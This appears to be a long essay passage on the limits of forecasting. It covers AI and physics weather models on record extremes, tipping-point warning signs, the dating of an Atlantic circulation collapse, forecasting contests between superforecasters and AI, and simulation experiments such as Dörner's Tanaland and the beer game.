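Weather with no precedent in the data is the kind most like a catastrophe. Physical equations still apply when temperatures pass an old record, but a neural network has only past examples to learn from. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. A later paper that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows that the ranking depends on how the forecasts are scored.

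Biegert and colleagues compared the European Centre's high-resolution model with three AI models, using forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022. They counted weather as a record when it was more extreme than anything seen at that place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The results below are for heat records and combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one that happened |
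|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics-based model scores better when researchers look only at days when a record occurred, because its many false alarms don't count. The AI models score better at longer lead times on a measure that penalises false alarms about three times as heavily as misses. Each measure involves a judgement about how much false alarms matter. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply would prefer more warnings, while one that would have to evacuate a hospital each time might not.

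The AI models in the table miss so many records because their training rewards them for predicting an average. Suppose a city's record is 39°C, and the true odds are 30% for 41°C and 70% for 35°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 36.8°C, so a network trained this way would never predict a record here. A single run of a perfect physics-based model would produce 41°C 30% of the time. It would miss 70% of the records, and 70% of the records it forecast would not happen. The European model's results for wind are similar, with both figures at 62%.

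An ensemble avoids the problem because it can give a record a 30% chance. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the European ensemble on heat records up to five days ahead. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. On 19 July 2022, for example, London was hotter than every forecast the European ensemble had made three and a half days earlier.

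A simple statistical correction reduced the European figure to 9–16%, so the physics-based ensemble's problem had mostly been overconfidence. But the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number. The AI ensembles also still scored better on measures that combine hits, misses and false alarms. This is good evidence for AI, though it covers only heat and a single year.

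*Beyond the record* (2026) reports that AI ensembles beat leading physics-based ones for most weather variables and lead times, even for conditions beyond local records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that AI models in operational use improved the forecasts in several respects. An AI model that is better on average can still predict rare behaviour badly. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did badly on the few typhoons that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

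Most of these tests are also easier than the word "unprecedented" suggests. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Seville, and a network trained on data from the whole planet has many examples of days that hot. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models learn from similar events in other regions, but still list unprecedented extremes among the models' known failures. If an event has never happened anywhere, the model has no other region to learn from, which is closer to the position of someone trying to foresee the first disaster from a new technology.

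### Chaotic systems that a model has not seen before

Some researchers train one model on many chaotic systems, then use it to forecast an unfamiliar one from a short record. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) repeatedly altered and combined 129 known systems to create about 20,000 new ones, and trained their model only on simulations of these. It forecast about 9,300 unseen systems more accurately than other pretrained models did. It also made competitive forecasts of real electronic circuits and the movements of a worm.

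The comparison needs a tougher baseline, such as the one in *Context Parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025). This very simple program finds the stretch of the record most like the latest one and copies whatever came next. On 135 chaotic systems, it beat several leading pretrained models, though the test did not include Panda. Many pretrained models seem to do little more than this kind of copying, and the forecasts of others drift towards the average.

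Copying from a past record also has a limit. If a system's states fill a space of *D* dimensions, finding a match twice as close takes a record about 2^*D* times as long. That is four times as much data for two dimensions and about a million times as much for 20. A match twice as close extends the forecast by only the time the error takes to double.

AI models can forecast weather from about 40 years of records, although Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting it from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years' worth. They attribute the difference partly to coarse-graining and partly to neural networks, which learn general rules, whereas the older method looked for close matches. The estimate applied to only one way of using the data, but pessimists took it as a limit on all forecasting from data. Step 4 of the pessimists' argument could involve the same mistake wherever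 it relies on how existing methods perform.

Other models forecast a system's long-run behaviour, which remains predictable even when the system is chaotic. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) describes DynaMix, a small network trained on only 34 systems. Given a short sample from each of 54 new systems, DynaMix reproduced the pattern of states each system visits in the long run better than much larger models did. Its short-term forecasts were only about as good as those of its strongest rivals. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) claim further improvements in long-run statistics in *ChaosNexus*, which used over 9,000 simulated systems. These models would help an engineer estimate how often an unfamiliar machine would overheat, provided that the machine kept working in the same way. They assume that the sample comes from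 a system with steady averages, an assumption that fails at a tipping point.

### Warning signs of a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change causes a large shift that may be hard or impossible to reverse. A canoe, for example, rights itself after a small lean but capsizes if it leans past a certain angle. Amplifying feedback often drives the shift, so tipping points are a natural example of step 1.

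The standard warning sign is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it loses stability. Let *x* be its distance from its usual state, and suppose that random pushes of strength *σ* keep disturbing it while it returns at a rate *k*. The variance of *x*, which measures the size of its fluctuations, is then

*σ*²/(2*k*),

and the correlation between two measurements a time *t* apart, called the autocorrelation, is

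e^(−*kt*).

As the system approaches the threshold, *k* falls towards zero. If it drops from 1 to 0.25 per year, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation between successive years rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Researchers can measure both without knowing the system's equations or what will push it past the threshold.

Rising variance and rising autocorrelation can both give false alarms. If the random disturbances double in strength, the variance quadruples even though the system is as stable as before. The autocorrelation would not change, so checking both helps. But if the disturbances become more persistent, as when droughts in a forest grow longer, both can rise without any loss of stability. Changes in measurement methods can have the same effect.

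Short records make the warning even harder to detect. With 50 yearly measurements, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.37 has a margin of error of about 0.26 either way. An early fall in *k* from 1 to 0.7 would raise the true autocorrelation only to 0.50, a change too small to distinguish from chance, so the warning becomes clear only when most of the stability has gone.

The signs can also be absent before a shift. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) lists cases in which a system tips without first losing its stability, because a large random shock pushes it over or because conditions change too fast for it to keep up. The second case matters here because the pessimists expect technology to bring faster change. Similarly, a person can carry a full tray safely across a room at walking pace but spill it by running, even though the tray is no less stable at any point along the way.

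Evidence from the distant past is mixed. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an excellent retrospective prediction of the shift about 34 million years ago from a planet with little ice to a much colder one. That shift was one of eight in the past climate that researchers checked for warning signs. But Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen found no such signs before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and concluded in 2010 that random fluctuations had probably triggered the warmings.

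Choosing records known to end in a shift also biases the test. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that when researchers simulate a stable system many times and keep only the runs that collapsed by chance, warning signs often seem to appear before the collapse. A fair test would also count how often these signs appear in systems that never tip.

Researchers rarely have the data for such a test. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) says that long, good records are scarce in ecology, and cites a large analysis of field data that could seldom detect thresholds. Some ecosystems may adapt gradually and never tip. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data, but that researchers have scarcely tried it on real data. High scores in simulations are therefore weak evidence of how often a government should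 expect false alarms and misses.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north at the surface and returns cold water south at depth. The salt makes the northern water dense enough to sink, which keeps the circulation going. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salt, so less water sinks, the current brings less salt, and the circulation weakens further. A collapse would cool northern Europe sharply and shift tropical rains. Because it would be a side effect of burning coal and oil, forecasting it is a fair test of whether anyone can foresee a technological catastrophe in time.

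In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute. They found rising variance and autocorrelation in these temperatures, and extrapolated the trends to estimate when the circulation would become unstable.

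The extrapolation assumes a saddle-node threshold, where the usual stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. If conditions move steadily towards it, *k*² falls in a straight line. Suppose *k* was 1 in 1900 and 0.8 in 2000. Then *k*² fell from 1 to 0.64 in a century and would reach zero in about 2178. If the value in 2000 was really 0.7, the date would be about 2096, and if it was 0.9, about 2426, so an error of 0.1 in one measurement can move the predicted collapse by roughly 80 to 250 years.

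In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to different temperature records and different substitutes for the circulation's strength, and got collapse dates from 2050 to 8065. *Predicting tipping points* raises a more basic doubt about whether the collapses in climate models are jumps between two stable states. They may instead be temporary responses to a disturbance, in which case the method is extrapolating towards a threshold that doesn't exist.

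The date of the collapse is disputed, but the physical mechanism is better established. A government that needs 30 years to cut emissions would already be too late to prevent a collapse in 2050, but would have about six thousand years to spare before one in 8065. It can't determine from the statistics which date is right, but it can still decide how much to spend on reducing the risk.

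## Forecasting contests on social events and new technologies

Foreseeing harm from a new technology requires predicting what people will buy, copy, invent and misuse, as well as how physical systems will behave. The best evidence of how well anyone can do this comes from experiments and contests that score people's forecasts against what happened.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

When a song becomes a surprise hit, it is hard to tell whether the experts misjudged it or nobody could have known, because history runs only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested the same songs in eight separate "worlds". On the study's website, Music Lab, 14,341 visitors, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only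 the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to the eight worlds, each of which started with no downloads and also showed how often its own earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among visitors who chose alone. Songs' popularity also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose alone. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by how they did among people choosing alone, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but songs of middling quality could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", ranked 26th of the 48 for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another.

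A simple game shows how copying can do this. Put one red and one blue ball in a bag, draw one at random, put it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but before the first draw it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Once the bag holds *N* balls and a share *p* of them are red, the final share typically differs from *p* by only about

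√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* + 1)).

With 100 balls, 60 of them red, that is 5 percentage points. Nobody can forecast the game before it starts, but anyone can forecast it quite well after watching the first hundred draws.

Music Lab is good evidence for step 1 of the pessimists' argument, that feedback amplifies small causes, and for step 2 where it concerns particular events. Salganik and colleagues argue that knowing more about the songs or the visitors could not have removed the unpredictability, because every world had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of visitors. Laplace's intellect could have predicted the hits by knowing who would arrive first and what they would like, but no record company will ever have that information. The kind of event was easier to foresee than the particular winners, because copying made the hits bigger in every world, whichever songs they were.

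### Whether the limit comes from the world, the data or the methods

Predicting what will happen to a person might be easier than predicting a hit, given enough information. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this with a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Entrants received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could train their models on the true outcomes for half of the families, and 160 teams submitted predictions for the rest.

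The organisers scored each entry by

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect entry would score 1, and one no more accurate than predicting the average would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score is based on squared errors, 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average. A simple model with four inputs (the mother's race, marital status and education, plus an earlier measure of the outcome) did almost as well as the winners and beat many entries.

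In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) then interviewed 40 of the families, many of whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, on a scale from 1 to 4, for a boy they call Charles, but his average was 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, instead of upstairs under his parents' supervision. A girl they call Bella fell behind after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. The researchers had collected their last data when the children were nine, before either event.

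Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the error in the model's estimate of the average outcome for each such group. More facts about each person reduce irreducible error, because fewer people look identical, but they tend to increase learning error, because each group then contains fewer cases to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 facts were a yes or no, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

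"Irreducible" error is a misleading term, because it means only that no better method could remove the error using the same data. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that new kinds of measurement may remove it, so nobody can know how close today's forecasts are to the true limit of accuracy. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. They define predictability as the upper limit of accuracy, and they want researchers to estimate it to see which forecasts are worth trying to improve. If Yan and Rahal are right, such an estimate holds only for the data used to make it, so poor contest results cannot establish the strong form of the pessimists' argument, which concerns every possible intelligence.

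A contest about births came closer to finding how accurate such predictions can be, because medical researchers already know a good deal about the role of chance in conception. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The researchers first used survey answers from about 1,400 people, and some then used government records on nearly six million.

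The best model based on survey data identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it picked out had one. The harmonic mean of those two figures, called the F1 score, was 0.76. The best model based on government records scored 0.59. Births were rarer among the people it was tested on, which lowers the score, but it was also less accurate than the survey model when both made predictions for the same people. A large language model trained on life histories did no better than older methods.

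Sivak and colleagues also simulated a population in which a forecaster knew everyone's age, relationship and plans, and could be wrong only because of luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. The forecaster scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a group like the one in the survey. On this rough measure, biological luck explains between a quarter and a little over half of the gap between the best model and a perfect score. Missing data, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck must explain the rest.

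The methods were probably not the main problem, because very different models failed on the same people and combining them didn't help. More records of the same sort wouldn't help much either, since accuracy hardly improved beyond about 100,000 people. Asking people whether they planned to have a child helped most. Their answers alone gave a score of 0.64, and nothing else in the survey could replace them.

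It is much easier to predict how many children will be born than who will have them. The number of births in the Netherlands usually changes by only a few percent from year to year, so hospitals can plan without predicting who will become a parent.

### What makes a good forecaster

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the best-known tests of political forecasting. From the 1980s to 2003, he asked 284 experts to estimate the probability of events such as changes of government and shifts in economic growth. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the average expert. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Forecasts were less accurate for events further in the future, and close to chance for those about five years ahead.

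Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers later led a team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events, most of them less than a year away. Their scores came from the average of

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. It rewards calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but calibration is not enough for a good score. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated and gets 0.21, while one who knew each day's weather in advance would get 0.

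About the top 2% of the volunteers became known as superforecasters, and most of them stayed well above average in later years. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

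In a chaotic system where errors grew tenfold every 60 days, a forecaster would need starting information 10,000 times as accurate to predict as well at 300 days as at 60. Superforecasters had much the same news as ordinary forecasters, so either errors about politics grow far more slowly than that, or ordinary forecasters made poor use of what they knew. In both cases, greater skill could extend the prediction horizon, at least within the first year.

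Measured intelligence accounts for little of that skill. Among the volunteers, the correlation between accuracy and scores on a test of abstract reasoning was a little over 0.2, so the test explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Even superforecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than only about 80% of the public. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of about 0.5. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy.

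These results probably understate the importance of intelligence because the volunteers were mostly well educated, just as a study of only professional basketball players might understate the importance of height in basketball. The correlation also cannot be extrapolated to minds far outside the human range.

### Forecasting the cost of a technology

Technology is easier to predict when the question is about price. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond gathered cost records for 53 technologies, including solar panels, transistors and DNA sequencing. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. A forecaster estimates the yearly change from *m* years of records and extends it *τ* years ahead.

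Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive, and because the old ones distorted the estimate of the trend. The new shocks add *K*² to the variance of the error each year, or *K*²*τ* in total. The estimated trend has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies any mistake in it by *τ*, which adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Farmer and Lafond also found that part of each shock tends to carry over into the next year, which raises the total by a factor of about 1.9 over long periods. The variance is then roughly

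1.9*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Solar panel costs fell by about 10% a year over the 33 years of records up to 2013, and *K* was about 0.15. The formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.6 either way for a forecast five years ahead, and a factor of nearly 3 for 2030, 17 years ahead. The central forecast for 2030 was about 18% of the 2013 price, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013.

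Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from earlier dates in the records, using only the data up to then, and comparing them with the costs that followed. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, about as fast as the model predicted. A planner can therefore know in advance roughly how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be, which is far more than anyone knows about forecasts of technological change in general. Longer records reduce only the part of the error that comes from misjudging the trend.

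The test covered only technologies with a clear record of improvement, so it may overstate the method's accuracy. It also covered only costs, not side effects, which is a more important limitation for the pessimists' argument. A perfect forecast of the price of synthetic DNA would show roughly when a hobbyist could afford to order a virus, but not whether anyone would.

### Experts on AI progress

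In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped found, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity and developments in technology over the following decades. By 2025 some of the short-range questions had answers. AI had progressed much faster than either group expected, as the table shows for three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

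| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Observed score on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Observed score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 2.3% probability happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss would prove little. Four misses in the same direction look worse, but anyone who underestimated AI in general would have got all four wrong, so they are closer to one large error than to four independent ones. The participants overestimated at least one other technology, expecting hydrogen made with clean electricity to become cheaper than it did.

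The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions the institute could score. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting a fast-changing technology, the kind the pessimists worry about most.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

AI systems are now roughly as good as superforecasters at some kinds of contest question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing contest called ForecastBench, which has two types of question. Dataset questions come automatically from public statistics, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025),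 superforecasters still led every AI model in the autumn of 2025, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first. The system also ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions, where they had led the best AI by 4.5 points out of 100 a few months earlier, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

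The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. It plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that new AI systems enter every two weeks, and that with enough attempts one of them will eventually pass the human score by luck. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

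A high score on market questions may also largely reflect the market's own knowledge. *The copier line*, an analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries, calculates that a forecaster who copied the market price shown with each question would score 70.93 on a scale where, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher than copying and the superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher, but no entry was reliably better once the analysis allowed for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both pass a more lenient test that treats them as the only two entries examined.

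*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a team of professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The professionals were still ahead in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). However, Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants.

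One season's ranking involves a good deal of luck. The top ten bots in the spring tournament had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, each with a margin of error about 8.5 points wide. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, describes the recent contests as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. The gap has clearly shrunk, but the evidence doesn't settle whether AI has already overtaken them.

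These contests mostly test short forecasts. ForecastBench's early rankings use questions that resolve within about ten days, and a system can join the main ranking after 50 days. Metaculus's spring tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, covered events between January and May (Metaculus, 2026). Nobody has shown that AI can match superforecasters 300 days ahead, or make useful political forecasts beyond five years, the point at which Tetlock's experts did little better than chance.

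Developers could try to test an AI system's long-range forecasts without waiting by asking it to forecast past events. But a model asked to predict 2020 as if it were 2010 has probably read about the pandemic. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which telling models to pretend they didn't know the answers failed. It also casts doubt on several claims that AI has beaten superforecasters, because they rely on questions whose answers were already known. A model trained only on old documents would give a fairer test.

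A bigger gap for disaster prevention is that most contest questions cover only whether something will happen, while a government also needs to know how much a proposed law would change the odds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Newer systems may be better, but nobody has published a proper comparison with superforecasters.

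### Catastrophes with no precedent

None of these contests directly scores forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Each year without the catastrophe favours the second forecaster, but only by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. After 20 such years the ratio is about 1.2 to 1, and it would take roughly 330 years to reach 20 to 1. Weather forecasters avoid this problem by combining thousands of forecasts, but a catastrophe that has never happened provides no cases to combine and no past frequency, or base rate, to start from.

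In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their estimates hardly moved closer. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had little relation to how much risk they saw, so those results didn't settle the disagreement either.

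Extinction forecasts can be scored only if people survive, so a forecaster who correctly saw a 10% risk will look too pessimistic. To give participants some incentive, the institute rewarded them for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought, but it measures agreement, and a group can agree on an inaccurate estimate, as the superforecasters did about the Mathematical Olympiad.

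Some warnings can't be scored even if everyone survives. Christiano gave no number for his "reasonable chance" of disaster within six months, so six months without one would not show that he was wrong. Other warnings turn out wrong because people act on them, like the epidemic forecasts that led a city to close its schools.

Contests also do not test whether forecasters can think of an event in the first place, since someone must do that before writing a question about it. For side effects, this is the most important part of foresight. A tournament held in 1890 could have included questions about medicine, but none about cancer from X-rays, because nobody had discovered X-rays yet. AI might help by suggesting harms that people have overlooked, but these contests do not score such suggestions.

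Forecasters can at least break a catastrophe into steps and check their predictions about the early ones. In a study published in 2025, the institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests soon suggested that an OpenAI model already had. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Nobody can yet tell whether the 1.5% and 0.4% estimates were right.

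## Laboratory experiments on managing systems with feedback

In the 1970s psychologists began to test how well people manage a simulated country, town or company. Unlike forecasters in a contest, participants can change the world they are tested on. They see the results of each decision before making the next, so they can correct their mistakes as they go, much as von Neumann and Popper recommended. If people can prevent harm without foreseeing it, they should do well in these simulations, where the rules never change and most problems grow slowly.

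Many participants in these experiments do badly. Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, gave participants almost unlimited power over Tanaland, an imaginary African country whose people live by farming and herding, and asked them to make life there better. They could drill wells, irrigate fields, buy tractors and improve medical care. According to *The Logic of Failure*, a blog post about Dörner's book of that name, most of them overlooked dangers they could have learned about by asking: the groundwater was limited, the population grew exponentially when food and health care allowed it, and large herds wore away the topsoil. The simulation typically ended with starving cattle, exhausted groundwater or more people than the food could support.

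A made-up example shows how early success can lead to famine. Suppose irrigation raises the harvest by half, and better medicine lets the population grow by 4% a year. Everyone has more to eat at first, but after about ten years the population has also grown by half, and each person has no more food than before. If the wells then run dry, the harvest falls back to its old level and each person has a third less food than at the start.

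A real aid project went wrong in a similar way. According to Dörner (1990), aid workers in the Moro region of Burkina Faso dug deep wells to improve life for semi-nomadic herders. The wells provided more water and better pasture, and the herds grew sharply, which led to a man-made catastrophe.

### Mayors of a simulated town

Dörner's best-known simulation put 48 people in charge of Lohhausen, a small town with its own watch factory, for ten simulated years. *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), another blog post on his book, reports that many of them ruined the town's economy. The mayors heard about many problems at once, from youth unemployment to a swimming pool that needed new tiles. They could ask any question and devise their own measures.

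In the lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, Dörner (1983) described how the best mayors differed from the worst. The worst tackled whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropped it as soon as another caught their attention. The best worked out what they wanted, kept similar priorities from one session to the next, and backed each main decision with several supporting ones. As the simulation went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also stopped more often to examine their own strategy.

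Some participants in Dörner's simulations reacted to failure in ways that could only make things worse. When a factory's output fell, some threatened to execute workers for sabotage, and others dismissed large numbers of workers as punishment. Some participants began to have headaches or forget appointments with the experimenters.

These comparisons don't prove that good habits caused the good results. A mayor whose town is thriving has fewer crises to deal with, which makes it easier to stick to a plan. Dörner also compared participants at the extremes, which makes the differences look larger than they are among ordinary participants. *notes on the logic of failure* (2016) adds that the experimenters seem to have had a lot of influence over which actions succeeded, and suggests treating the studies as exploratory.

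### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, which teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for management students, four players run a supply chain as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer down the chain and order more from the player above, except the factory, which orders its own production. Beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs the team $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

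A simplified version with one seller shows how the problem starts. The seller has 12 cases of beer in stock, and customers have been buying four a week. From week 1 on, they buy eight. Each order takes three weeks to arrive. Every week the seller orders eight cases to replace the ones sold, plus enough to bring the stock back to 12, but forgets to subtract the beer already on its way.

A more careful seller also counts beer that has been ordered but has not arrived. To have 12 cases in stock and eight arriving every week, this seller needs a total of 36 cases in stock or on order, and each week orders enough to bring the total back to 36.

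| Week | Stock of the forgetful seller | New order | Stock of the careful seller | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The forgetful seller orders the same missing cases several times before the first ones arrive. By week 13 this seller has run out again, owes customers four cases, and orders 24, the largest order so far. A better forecast of demand wouldn't help, because both sellers know that customers want eight cases a week. The swings come from overcorrecting during a delay, as control theory predicts.

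In the full game, each player's orders become the next player's demand. A wholesaler who supplied the forgetful seller would see orders rise from four cases to 20 and then fall to zero. If the wholesaler reacted the same way, the distributor would see even larger swings.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published in a journal in 1989), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology management researcher John Sterman, analysed games played by 11 teams of students and business executives over about 36 simulated weeks. The average team's costs were $2,028. A simple ordering rule, using the same limited information as the players, would have cost $204, and the best possible play might have cost less. Customers never ordered more than eight cases a week, but on average retailers' orders peaked at 15, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. Sterman discarded most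 of the 48 games he recorded because of bookkeeping errors. These errors were slightly more common in the most expensive games, so typical teams may have done worse than the 11 he analysed.

He then estimated the rule that each player seemed to follow. On average, players counted only about a third of the beer on its way to them, while the best rule counted all of it. In a team called Grizzly, the player running the factory ignored this beer, and when the distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, the factory's orders rose from four to 50. In a team called Suds, the factory player counted all of it and changed orders by less than the distributor had. The person in charge of a factory therefore partly determined whether a disturbance grew or shrank as it passed through. This weakens step 1, the claim that feedback amplifies small causes, if the pessimists mean that nobody can prevent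 the amplification.

Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had ordered, they typically drew orders rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. Many were shocked to learn that orders had doubled once and then stayed the same. They thought they could have done better by forecasting demand more accurately. Sterman replied that even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores beer in transit from ordering too much.

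In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Croson and Donohue tested whether better information would solve the problem. They told all the players how likely each level of customer demand was, but the swings still grew along the chain. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), they also found that letting players see one another's stocks reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

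### Whether intelligence or training helps

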